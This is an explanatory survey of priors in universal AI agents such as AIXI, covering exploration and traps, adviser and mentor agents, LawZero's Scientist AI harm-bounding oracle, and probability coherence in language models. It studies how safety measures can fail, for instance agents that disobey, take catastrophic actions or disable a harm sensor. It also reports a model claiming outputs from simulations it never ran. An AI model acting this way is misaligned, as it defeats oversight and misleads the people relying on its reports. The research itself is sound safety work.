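These results undermine several claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. One such claim relies on a 2007 proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. But for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI imitate that policy almost perfectly. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with some universal priors, AIXI scores almost as low on the measure as any agent can.

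They get the same result by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure. Whatever AIXI does first, we can give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes that first action forever and rewards any other first action. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that start differently score close to 1. Doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy under at least one universal prior.

Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is Wald's idea of an undominated rule applied to environments. The claim is true, but Leike and Hutter proved that it is also true of every other policy, so Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any of them. Suppose a rival seems to beat an agent that always prints 0. At some point the rival must print something else. There is a computable environment that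 leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that prints 0 and nothing to one that doesn't. The rival does worse there. We can construct such an environment for any policy and any rival.

AIXI can fail at simple tasks too. If it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. It then keeps averaging 1/3 per step, although random guessing would average 1/2. If AIXI cared only about the next reward, no threat of future punishment could hold it to that policy, and it would predict well. In some other settings, a Bayesian agent also recovers from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter mention one in which the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always return to them, and it looks further ahead as time passes.

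AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it is following, but it may never learn whether another policy would be better. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI's preference for simple environments may be a principled choice, as *From AGI to ASI* calls it, but the dogmatic prior also comes from counting program lengths on a universal machine.

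### Making the agent explore

One remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Researchers judge such an agent by whether it is asymptotically optimal. They compare, at each step, the reward the agent can expect from now on with the reward the best policy could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. In 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

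The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then, and to do so less often as time goes on. Suppose the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and that something important can be seen only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of times it explores at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1. The agent could easily miss the important thing for ever. Cohen and colleagues describe three better methods:

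- With Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random, in proportion to its current probabilities, and for a while acts as if that environment were the real one.
- An agent called BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and that amount gradually falls.
- An agent called Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

All three would free Dai's agent. With Thompson sampling, it would pick a hypothesis other than Hell about once in every thousand tries, so it would soon print another sentence and discover that nothing terrible happened. With BayesExp, it would calculate how much it could expect to learn by disobeying. If one attempt would settle whether Hell is real, the expected gain is only about 0.011 bits, because the agent is already nearly certain. But the minimum gain it requires before exploring eventually falls below that,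 and it then disobeys.

Thompson sampling and BayesExp are weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommended Thompson sampling to relieve the problem of dogmatic priors. These methods help an agent whose fears are false. But BayesExp would disobey while still 99.9% sure that it would lose everything by disobeying, and it would do the same if the danger were real.

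### Why exploring everything is dangerous

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is fatal. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that, in a world where the agent never runs out of chances to destroy itself, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has usually lost many other abilities too. The proof requires that the real world doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, but the result holds for the three agents above even without that condition.

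The main step of the proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some plan 50 times with poor results and will never try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. To do well in every computable environment, the agent must therefore try the plan again, and the same argument applies after each later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

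Being destroyed doesn't count against the agent's optimality, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in a trap no policy does better. Leike and Hutter had already pointed out that an agent could become weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. An agent that must settle every such question will jump. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

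Dai argued that no moderate rate of exploration is safe for every prior. In Dai's thought experiment, two theories of physics fit all the observations so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it has to depend on how probable that theory is. An agent with a good prior would explore the right amount without being told to, and no fixed rate is right for an agent with a bad prior.

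Extra exploration also does little for an agent whose prior is too optimistic. In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues in which the lever with the higher reward was usually dangerous, a Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% instead of 99% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. Adding exploration through Thompson sampling lowered this only to 64.5%. With the correct prior, the figures were 4% without Thompson sampling and 7.5% with it.

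### Kosoy and Dai on a protected learning phase

In an online discussion of the dogmatic prior result, Kosoy argued that there is no correct prior to look for and that designers should instead give an AI a "pure learning" phase, in which human operators override its choices and make it do things it would have avoided. The operators would make Dai's agent print a different sentence, and after receiving an ordinary reward, it would stop believing in Hell.

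Kosoy expected all universal priors to lead to the same beliefs if the phase lasted long enough. A ridiculous prior would need an extremely long phase, so designers would still have to start from a reasonably good one.

Dai asked how the operators would know when to stop. Suppose the AI's prior gives a lot of weight to a world like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. The learning phase would provide no evidence against that world, because it looks the same as ours until someone blows up the sun.

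Suppose the AI expects a reward of 0.5 per step if it leaves the sun alone, and is 60% sure that destroying the sun would bring a reward of 1 per step forever. Destroying the sun is then worth at least 0.6 per step, so the AI will do it once it is able to. After years of supervised learning, the probability will still be 60%. The operators could correct the false fear of Hell by making the AI do something harmless, but correcting the false hope about the sun in the same way would require destroying the sun.

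Dai then argued that an AI with a good prior does not need the learning phase, because it will explore sensibly without help, and that an AI with a bad prior may keep some disastrous beliefs even after the phase. The phase would be useful for a prior that is not good enough at first but reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration. As far as Dai knew, nobody had proposed such a prior.

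Kosoy answered that even a perfect prior wouldn't remove the need to learn. If we found a formula for the right prior and gave it to an AI, the AI couldn't work out all the formula's consequences at once, so it would in effect start with a different, rougher prior. Kosoy had earlier suggested that an AI should rely on frequentist-style guarantees while it was less intelligent than people, and become fully Bayesian only later.

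One version of this idea was to begin with a stage in which the AI received no outside information. Dai was sceptical, because people learn mathematics while also dealing with the world, and an AI that couldn't do both at once seemed badly designed. Kosoy replied that an AI is more fragile than a person in one respect, because it may be able to change its own workings irreversibly. Kosoy wasn't sure that the outside information had to be blocked.

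Kosoy wanted a learning phase because an AI with limited computing power needs time to work out what its prior implies. This is a good reason, but it doesn't answer the example of the sun, because the AI could work out those implications perfectly and still want to destroy the sun.

A learning phase is easier to defend if we assume that an agent can explore the world safely in stages. A weak agent goes first and rarely does anything irreversible. A stronger one then starts from what the weak one learned, and so on. If the weak agent has a one in a million chance of falling into a trap at each step and runs for 10,000 steps, the total risk is about 1%. Cohen and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child, for whom a broken arm is tolerable but a broken neck is not. But the assumption may be false, and the AI can't test it without taking the risks that the assumption is meant to rule out.

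### Asking an adviser before taking risks

Kosoy's later work replaces the separate learning phase with an adviser the agent can consult at any time. In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can hand any decision to the adviser, who knows how the world works and what the agent is supposed to achieve.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of possible worlds to explain why an agent needs such help. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, any method it uses will fail badly in at least one of them, because the first action that would tell it which world it is in may also trap it in the zero-reward state.

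Now suppose the agent can let an adviser choose, and knows that the adviser never walks into traps. If the adviser chooses a, then a is safe and the agent is in the first world. It has learned this without taking any risk. Kosoy's general method extends this reasoning to any finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and how the adviser would behave in it:

- At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans to act in the best way for that hypothesis.
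- Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds. If the adviser might take this action under all of them, the agent goes ahead. If not, it normally lets the adviser decide.
- It updates on what it sees, including the adviser's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes too small.

The adviser has to be what Kosoy calls "sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and they take the best action with at least some small probability. They needn't be good at the task. If there are ten levers and all are safe, a person who pulls them at random qualifies. An agent that always deferred to such a person would earn much less reward than it could, so it also has to learn to act for itself.

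This method can keep the agent from destroying the sun. A sane adviser would never destroy it in the ordinary world, so the agent will not do so on its own while it takes that world seriously. The adviser's restraint also gives the agent evidence that no safe experiment could provide. If destroying the sun were the best action, the adviser would do it at least occasionally, say 1% of the time. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two worlds equally probable, then lets the adviser decide on 500 occasions when destroying the sun is possible. If the adviser leaves the sun alone each time, the agent's probability for the world with the wonderful explosion falls below 1%.

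Kosoy proved that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the length of time it plans for. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its total regret grows by a factor of 1,000, and the number of times it asks for help grows by a factor of roughly 10. So the agent asks for help on a smaller share of its decisions as it plans further ahead.

However, the limit on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses, raised to the power 1.5. With 10,000 hypotheses, this multiplies the limit by a million. Leaving aside the other factors, the agent would have to look about 10²⁴ steps ahead for the guarantee to be meaningful. The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions, and at least one true hypothesis. Someone still has to choose the list of hypotheses, which partly serves as a prior.

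The assumption about the adviser may be harder to satisfy than it looks. A person who behaves sensibly in everyday life may not do so in the unusual situations where an AI would ask for help. An advanced AI might also understand a plan's dangers much better than the person it asks.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed a similar agent, called Mentee, for all computable environments. Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over what its mentor might do. It is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Both priors contain a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much Mentee can learn, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

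The experiment ran Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, using John Aslanides's software for testing agents like AIXI. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

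Kosoy's agent asks for help because it can't show that an action is safe, while Mentee asks because it wants to learn and otherwise takes the action it believes is best. This difference matters when the prior is bad. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when it acts on its own, by generalising badly from what it has seen. If Mentee were 60% sure that blowing up the sun would be very good, having a careful mentor wouldn't necessarily stop it.

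An apparently simpler safeguard is to train a model of what a trusted person would do and penalise the AI for straying from it. Cohen (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argues that this becomes unreliable if the model is a Bayesian predictor and the AI is advanced enough. The usual penalty depends on how improbable the AI's behaviour is under the model. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the situation wasn't in the model's training data and the model gives the action a probability of 1%. An AI that takes the action with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 100, about 4.6, and the reward may outweigh that. The model's probabilities in unfamiliar situations depend heavily on its prior, so the safeguard is weakest where we would most want it. Cohen found some evidence of the problem in a language model, although that model was too weak to show the predicted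 failure exactly. The paper proposes a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Universal agents since 2025

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward and notes that proving objective optimality is difficult for universal agents, which are meant to succeed in almost any environment. These agents cannot rely on the simplifying assumptions that make such proofs easy.

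Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a new guarantee for an agent called AIQI. Unlike AIXI, which predicts how the world will respond and plans ahead, AIQI uses its own past to predict how much reward will follow each action, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It also acts at random at a small, constant rate. If its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best policy available from its current position. That condition is awkward because those rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its hypotheses.

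The constant rate of random action avoids the problem of exploring too rarely, but it does not protect against traps. Suppose we want AIQI to come within 0.05 of the best policy, and each step counts 99% as much as the one before. The theorem then allows at most one random choice in 20,000 steps. At that rate, if one of ten actions is always fatal, AIQI will take it at random about once in 200,000 steps. The guarantee still holds after the accident, because it compares AIQI only with what is still possible afterwards.

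Kim and Lee also found a weakness in AIQI that matters for Kosoy's idea of a protected learning phase. If someone else controls AIQI's actions while it learns, it learns how much reward follows each action when that person also chooses the later actions. For example, if its operators played a strong chess opening and then always blundered, AIQI would learn that the opening leads to defeat, even if it could have won from there. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI can learn to act optimally from somebody else's choices in any class of environments where some policy can, but Leike and Hutter point out that no policy can do so in the class of all computable environments.

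## What sets the prior in AI systems being built now

Most AI systems in use today have a prior only in a loose sense, as a by-product of how developers design and train them. But at least one project is trying to build a powerful AI whose answers approximate those of an ideal Bayesian. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit behind it, in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

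LawZero calls its planned system Scientist AI, after an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature but has no preference about how events turn out. The system would estimate probabilities and explain them without pursuing goals of its own, and people could use it to check other AIs' proposed actions. It would still need a prior over theories about the world.

### Scientist AI and its prior

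*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original two-part plan. A world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by Bayes' rule. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and start with equal priors. One gives a proposed action a 40% chance of killing people, and the other gives it no chance. Ordinary training may select either theory, and a system that used only the second would put the risk at zero. Averaging the two gives a 20% chance, which is enough to stop the action.

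The plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives each theory a prior probability that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it "in some chosen language". Like the universal prior, which it closely resembles, this prior depends on the choice of language. The paper calls that choice an important question but leaves it open, along with whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between different ways of writing theories.

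### A bound on the probability of harm

An average can still understate a danger that only an improbable theory predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a stricter test in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagined a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. To be sure of not underestimating a risk, the committee would have to use the prediction of whichever member expects the most harm.

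A real system would have a vast number of theories, many of them absurd, so the method keeps only the plausible ones:

- Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the evidence so far.
- Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory above it.
- Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives the action, and block the action if this is above a set limit.

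Suppose the system has four theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 2% |
| Third | 9% | 40% |
| Fourth | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is 5.7%. If α is 0.2, only the first two theories remain and the estimated risk is 2%, below the average. At 0.05, the third also remains and the estimate is 40%. At 0.005, all four remain and the estimate is 90%.

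The theorem says how small α has to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate will never fall below the true risk, however long the system runs, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof uses the fact that unlucky data can make the true theory look improbable, but the chance that its probability ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the probability doesn't drop that far, it stays above α and the method keeps the theory. The data need not be independent, so the result covers an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

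The true theory must therefore have a prior above zero, and the designer must know roughly how large that prior is without knowing which theory is true. If the prior is 1 in 1,024 and we want 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. The method could then keep as many as 14,000 theories, even if the leading theory has a probability of 50%, and any one of them could block an action. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to state, the maximum rises to about 10³⁰². The guarantee would still hold, but perhaps only because the system refused to do anything. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution among their open problems.

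The method was tested on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever had a known set of ten yes-or-no features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden lists determined which features raised the average reward. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, which imitated cases where profit conflicts with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

The method rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. It blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0, so the agent was safe but earned little. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes worse. Even a version that used the true theory had many explosions when the limit on risk was 10% per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk would cause an explosion about 93% of the time.

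This was also a rather favourable test, because the computer drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent had as its prior. The results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

The method has one clear advantage over trusting the most probable theory. Suppose one theory correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes only when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so the odds between them stay where the prior set them. An AI that trusted the second theory might predict no harm from disabling the sensor. If α is small enough, the method will probably keep both theories, and if the first counts disabling the sensor as harmful, the method can block the first attempt.

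### The 2026 safety case

LawZero's fullest technical account so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Theories are now causal models written as programs. The prior must give every such model a positive probability, and at least one model must be correct. Bengio and colleagues support the second condition by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

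They also want the prior to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and their example is again a preference for short descriptions. Neutral here means that a theory's probability must not depend on what would happen if people used the resulting AI. This excludes a prior rigged to steer the world, but it doesn't pick out one prior. Two designers could choose different programming languages for innocent reasons, and both priors would be neutral even if they gave some theory enormously different probabilities.

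The design also changes what counts as evidence. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the AI's data will include only the fact that the page contains this claim. The AI must judge from all its evidence whether the claim is true. This should stop it from treating a popular claim as a measurement. But how far it trusts a source will depend partly on its prior, especially where it can't check the source's claims.

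The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network whose answers are misleading in a coordinated way. Suppose that, among networks with any given level of training error, at most a fraction R are dangerous before training, and that training makes them at most C times as common. Then

probability of ending up with a dangerous network ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many errors that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this argument as the core of the safety case. The theorem doesn't supply either number. R depends on how networks are distributed before training,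 so the argument in effect needs a second prior, over networks instead of theories.

The theorem also measures danger by the AI's ideal posterior, not by what would really happen. If a bad prior makes the posterior treat a deadly action as safe, an honest network will also rate it as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes and from a deliberately engineered prior from their guarantee, and they say that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question. More computing power would bring the network closer to the posterior but would not correct the posterior.

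They plan to train the network from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. However, the 2025 plan included a short-term version that would adapt an existing model to check proposed actions. The prior in that version would come partly from what the model had already learned.

### How networks come to prefer some functions

Many settings of a neural network's parameters usually fit the training examples equally well but lead to different predictions for new cases. Something has to favour some of these settings over others, and it plays much the same role as a prior.

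A network with no such preference could not learn from experience. Suppose we know whether three of four animals are cats and have to guess about the fourth. If we apply the principle of indifference to labellings, every way of labelling all four is equally likely, so the fourth has a 50% chance of being a cat whatever we know about the others. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning generalise this by showing that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no labellings.

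Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer that real data are nothing like a random labelling. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet real datasets usually compress a great deal. They argue that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of simple patterns, even in areas they weren't designed for. In one experiment, they turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each feature, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make useful predictions, and a mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed explained most of their performance.

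Goldblum and colleagues also invented simple languages for generating number sequences so they could measure each sequence's complexity. The language model GPT-3 gave simpler sequences exponentially higher probability, and the effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT models with random weights gave simpler sequences higher probability, so part of this bias comes from the network's architecture.

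Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that much simpler models can work in the same way. The example is fitting a curve to points with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x. A 2nd-order polynomial can use powers only up to x², while a 15th-order one can bend to fit almost anything, including noise. Wilson added a penalty for using high powers:

total penalty = misfit to the data + sum of γʲ × wⱼ²

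Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty, and a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. We can read this penalty as a Bayesian prior in which high powers are very improbable but never impossible. Wilson compared the three kinds of polynomial on three problems of differing complexity, with various amounts of data and 100 repetitions. The 15th-order polynomial with the penalty matched or beat the other two in every case.

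The 2nd-order polynomial assigns zero probability to complicated curves, so more data can't help it find one. The agent that was certain its coin was fair had the same problem. Wilson reports a similar result for networks that analyse molecules. A mild preference for answers that stay the same when the molecule is rotated worked about as well as building that rule into the network, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

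None of this identifies a canonical prior. The architecture determines how a preference among internal settings translates into a preference among functions, so a different architecture can produce a different prior. Wilson gives the example of a standard textbook that used a prior treating all powers alike and concluded that Bayesian methods favour polynomials of moderate order. With a prior that made high powers less probable, the same method could have favoured an order as high as we like.

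### Priors learned from simulated data

Designers can also choose a network's prior by choosing its training data. Suppose a computer simulates millions of coins, picking each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. We train a network to predict the next toss and grade its predictions with the log score. Among the simulated coins that start with two heads, three quarters land heads on the third toss, so the network does best by answering 75%. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the same answer, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

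If half the simulated coins are fair and half have two heads, the best estimate after two heads is a 90% chance that the next flip is heads. Once a tail appears, a perfectly trained network will predict a 50% chance of heads on every later flip, even if the real coin lands tails nine times out of ten.

Researchers call these systems prior-fitted networks. *α-PFN* (2026) explains that the method can approximate the predictions of any prior we can sample from. The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN's developers trained it on about 130 million artificial datasets generated from simulated systems of cause and effect. Given a real table, it makes predictions without further training.

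These networks work on real tables they have never seen, but only within limits. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes newer models of the same kind, states that such a network works well to the extent that the real table resembles tables drawn from the prior. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) looks for ways to detect when the data have moved far enough from that prior to cause harm. A designer who uses this approach still has to decide how to set the prior, because someone must choose the simulator.

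*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained several kinds of network on the output of programs for a universal Turing machine, to try to get them to imitate Solomonoff induction. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) reports that the Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, often did best of all on sequences no longer than those in training but often did worst on longer ones. This was probably because of how they kept track of a symbol's position, since they had not been trained on positions beyond 256. Although the training data were as general as the designers could make them, a detail of the architecture seems to have determined how the Transformers behaved on sequences longer than those in training.

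### Whether language models have one prior

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so nobody chooses a simulator for them. It isn't obvious that they have a single prior. If a model's answers violate the rules of probability, no prior could have produced them.

In the study mentioned earlier, which had to supply the models with a prior, Filbry and colleagues first tested whether the models' own probabilities were coherent. They asked three models about future events, in 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule, which left the models open to Dutch books. When they asked related questions in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

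They then tested updating with invented proteins, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They gave each model a prior over eight classes of protein and the results of up to six experiments. By the end, models that didn't reason step by step gave the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian did. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the correct posterior, and one matched the exact Bayesian throughout. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian.

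*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether newer models give probabilities that are consistent with each other, which matters for Scientist AI. For example, if a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its claim has a 90% chance of being true if it is careful and a 50% chance if it isn't, the claim's overall probability must be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash gave seven models records from which to estimate such probabilities, asked for each one in a separate call, and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the average gap between the two and the average error of the direct answer, both in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

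| Model | Gap between the two answers | Error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The best two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, even though no call had access to the answers from the others. Some of the other models' gaps came from small changes in wording, and averaging several answers would shrink them. But Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku still had substantial gaps however Potash phrased the question. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, because even the most coherent model's errors were about four times the size of its gaps.

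Potash's questions came with the relevant evidence, while Filbry and colleagues' questions about the future left the models to rely on what they already knew. This may be why separate chats caused so much more incoherence in the earlier study, although the models were different too. Potash found almost no incoherence on invented problems where the records stated every number and the answer was a straightforward calculation. The gaps were larger for claims with several linked parts, and when the evidence for those claims was described vaguely, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Some of DeepSeek's persistent errors came even on problems that stated every number. Models seem to handle a prior fairly well when someone gives them one and the problem is simple, and to often be less reliable when they have to supply their own.

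Another test concerns how beliefs change. A Bayesian who is 70% confident in a claim may expect to become more or less confident, but the possible changes, weighted by probability, must average zero, because otherwise it should have changed its estimate already. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this rule to measure entrenchment. If a model that already leans towards a claim predictably leans further after thinking about it, its earlier opinion is affecting the update as if it were new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models broke the rule even on simple problems such as coin tosses.

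### Familiar predictions and rare choices

Trained networks plainly predict well without anyone having justified their priors. A bound that Wilson uses helps to explain why. Take a network h with prior probability P(h), trained on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is higher than its error rate in training by no more than

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

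Suppose the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, and so gets a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and there are a million training examples. With 95% confidence, the gap between its error on those examples and its error on new ones is at most 5.9 percentage points. If we switch to a language in which the network takes 1,000 more bits, its prior becomes about 10³⁰¹ times smaller, but the limit rises only to 6.2 points. The limit holds even if the prior is wrong or excludes the truth, as long as we choose the prior before seeing the data. A poor choice only makes the limit looser.

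This is encouraging for systems meant to recognise photographs or predict delays, but the bound limits only the average error over cases like those in training. A network that made no errors in training could be wrong about one new case in 17 and still satisfy the bound, which doesn't show which cases those would be. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of cases that training never included.

Ordinary testing has the same gap. If a system makes a disastrous mistake in one situation out of 100,000, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 random tests without making it. Developers can wait for the mistake, correct it and retrain the system if the damage is reversible, but not if the first mistake leads into a trap.

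Searching for the best action makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose an agent compares 10,000 plans, and its predictions are accurate for all but one, which it wrongly expects to be the best. A random choice would almost certainly avoid that plan, but the agent will pick it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls such plans "false treasures" and suggests that averaging over many theories may expose them. That will work only if the theories that predict the danger have enough weight, and for a plan unlike anything anyone has tried, that weight may still depend mostly on the prior.
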